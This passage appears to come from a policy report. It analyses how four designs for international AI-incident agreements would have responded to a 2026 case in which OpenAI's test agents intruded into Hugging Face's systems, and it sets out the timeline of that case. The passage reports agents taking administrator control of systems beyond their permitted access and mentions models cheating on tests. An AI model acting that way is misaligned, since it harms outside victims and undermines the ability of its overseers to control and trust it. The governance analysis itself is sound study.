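|---|---|---|---|
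| 11–13 July | Had not noticed that its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems | Detected and stopped the attack, but didn't know who was behind it | No public information |
| 16 July | Had not connected the attack with its own agents | Announced the attack and said it had told law enforcement | Knew that an AI agent had attacked, but not whose |
| 20 July | Found evidence that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face | Learned who was probably responsible | Learned this the next day |
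| 26 August | Published its technical report | Had already published and corrected a fuller account | Could read OpenAI's report and the outside analysis |

The dates for OpenAI come mainly from its own report, so outsiders have limited means of checking what its staff knew. Other accounts agree on the main sequence of events. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (Tom's Hardware), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (The Record) confirms that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it made its announcement.

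OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to 16 July. A separate security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to look more closely at the tests. The next day they found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. The two investigations turned out to concern the same attack.

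Earlier, on 27 June, an alert had led OpenAI's responders to odd behaviour in one of these tests, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal system, and they shut the system down. They restricted what the agents could do, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

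### When four designs would have convened

Suppose the United States, China and other countries had an agreement in July 2026 covering serious incidents with AI agents. The dates below are estimates because they depend on how governments would have behaved.

| Design | Earliest likely date | Basis for the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| One state can call a meeting | 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement |
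| An expert gatekeeper decides | 16 to 21 July | The announcement and the companies' answers |
| Members vote to approve a meeting | After 21 July, if at all | OpenAI's public admission |
| A company report triggers a meeting automatically | 5 July, 20 July or never | Whatever the definition requires the company to report |

#### A request by one state

Any government that read Hugging Face's announcement could have called a meeting on 16 July. Under the rule for when to convene, even a small chance that a laboratory had lost control of its agents might have justified one. Members could have asked every AI company in their territory to check its systems. OpenAI might then have found the cause a few days sooner, which would have been useful because its agents were still breaking into its internal systems on 19 July.

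The same meeting would have been a good opportunity for grandstanding. For four days nobody knew whose agents had attacked, so any member could have accused a rival, and nobody could have disproved the accusation right away. After 21 July, a rival could have kept calling meetings to demand details of OpenAI's unreleased model. These demands would have been hard to dismiss because people in the industry wanted the same information, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported.

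This design would also produce false alarms. OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to start using groups of agents deliberately. If they do, announcements like Hugging Face's will become common, and most will concern ordinary crime rather than a laboratory that has lost control.

#### An approval vote

On 16 July, supporters of a meeting would have had to persuade a majority without knowing who was responsible or whether the danger was over. The evidence became strong only when OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended. By then, opponents could have questioned whether there was still an emergency.

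This design would have caused the fewest needless meetings, but members would probably have met too late or not at all. They could also have voted with their allies, as they did over Sri Lanka. In that case, American partners would have called the matter closed, while American rivals would have called it a crisis. If the rule had required consensus between the United States and China, Washington alone could have blocked a meeting about an American company.

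#### An expert gatekeeper

An official with powers like those of WHO's Director-General could have acted on the announcement without waiting for a government to complain. The official would probably have started by privately asking the main AI developers whether their agents were involved.

If asked on 17 July, OpenAI might honestly have said that it knew of no involvement, then had to correct itself three days later. An early denial is weak evidence even when the company is being honest. An official who accepted it could have set aside a real emergency, but ignoring all such denials would have meant convening over many incidents that had nothing to do with the companies.

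The victim's account changed too. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face added a detailed account on 27 July, later corrected the length of the attack, and on 30 July corrected what it had written about other organisations' roles. Dubach thinks the company's cautious first notice was appropriate given what it knew. A gatekeeper who demanded a complete account before convening a meeting would have waited at least two weeks.

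Companies could exploit this design by controlling what the official sees. A company that answers every question about one week in July can appear fully cooperative even if the important signs came in May. Its home government could also press the official to be patient, much as observers suspected China of doing over COVID-19.

#### An automatic trigger

A trigger that depends on a company's own report could have been either the fastest design or the slowest. If the definition had included AI agents taking control of a company's internal systems, OpenAI's discovery on 5 July might have triggered a meeting six days before the intrusion into Hugging Face. Advance warning would not have been possible under any of the other designs.

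A definition that broad would also cover many less serious events. OpenAI describes cheating in tests as a long-standing problem that affects all current leading language models. Most cheating doesn't compromise a whole system, but companies that feared being penalized for not reporting would report even doubtful cases. Officials would soon have more reports than they could read.

If the definition had required harm outside the company, the trigger would have gone off on 20 July, when OpenAI found the connection. If it had required death or serious injury, the trigger would never have gone off. Drafters could also count the victim's report, which would have moved the date from 20 July to 16 July, but then a company could set off an international meeting about its competitor.

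Threshold shaping could happen here without anyone lying. In early July OpenAI's staff dealt with the event largely as a security fault in another company's software. They probably believed it was one, and this would also have been the most convenient way to classify the event under a treaty. An automatic trigger removes politics from the decision to meet, but the people with the most reason to play down an event still judge what happened.

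### If the victim had been in another country

Both companies have their headquarters in the United States, so neither the American nor the Chinese government had to wonder whether the other had attacked it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that if AI agents entered sensitive systems in either country, it is "unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other" that no deliberate attack was under way.

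Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital network on 11 July, and China had used the new channel on 16 July to ask whether an American company was responsible. US officials would have asked OpenAI, been told that it knew of nothing, and passed that answer on to China. Four days later they would have had to withdraw the denial. Chinese officials might well have concluded that the Americans had lied until they were caught, and trusted their next answer less.

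A better first answer would be that nobody knows yet and the companies are checking, but this only helps if both governments have agreed beforehand that such an answer isn't an admission. Cross-border incidents have already happened. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA.

### How easily should the alarm go off?

People who want early triggers that are easy to invoke argue that some mistakes with AI can't be undone. Scher and colleagues write that building a superintelligence, by anyone anywhere, "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. If missing an emergency does that much harm, the rule for when to convene justifies a meeting on very weak evidence. Speed also matters more than in older treaties. Scher and colleagues allow five days for a reply to a concern,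 half the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten, and think even that may be too long. The Hugging Face case supports them here, because the intrusion was over within three days and it took another week to identify whose agents were responsible.

Others fear that rivals would misuse a trigger that is easy to invoke, or that needless alarms would discredit it. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. He thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A government with this view could treat a single needless alarm as grounds for leaving the agreement.

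A penalty for abusing the trigger would not easily reassure either side. In the worked example of partisan judges, the penalty deterred the judges' sincere opponents but not their insincere allies. On a council divided between partners of the United States and partners of China, each country would expect the other's partners to judge its requests with the same bias.

The two camps disagree less about meetings than about what should follow them. A call between a few technical experts barely disrupts a company's work, so rivals would gain little from abusing it, but it can't stop a dangerous training run. An alarm that halts training could prevent a catastrophe, but the power to halt training would also give rivals a reason to abuse it. Someone who thinks that missing a real danger could lead to extinction will accept many mistaken halts, while someone who expects a serious but recoverable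 accident will accept very few. OpenAI's discovery on 5 July might have justified a call between experts, but few governments would have accepted it as a reason to stop a company's training.
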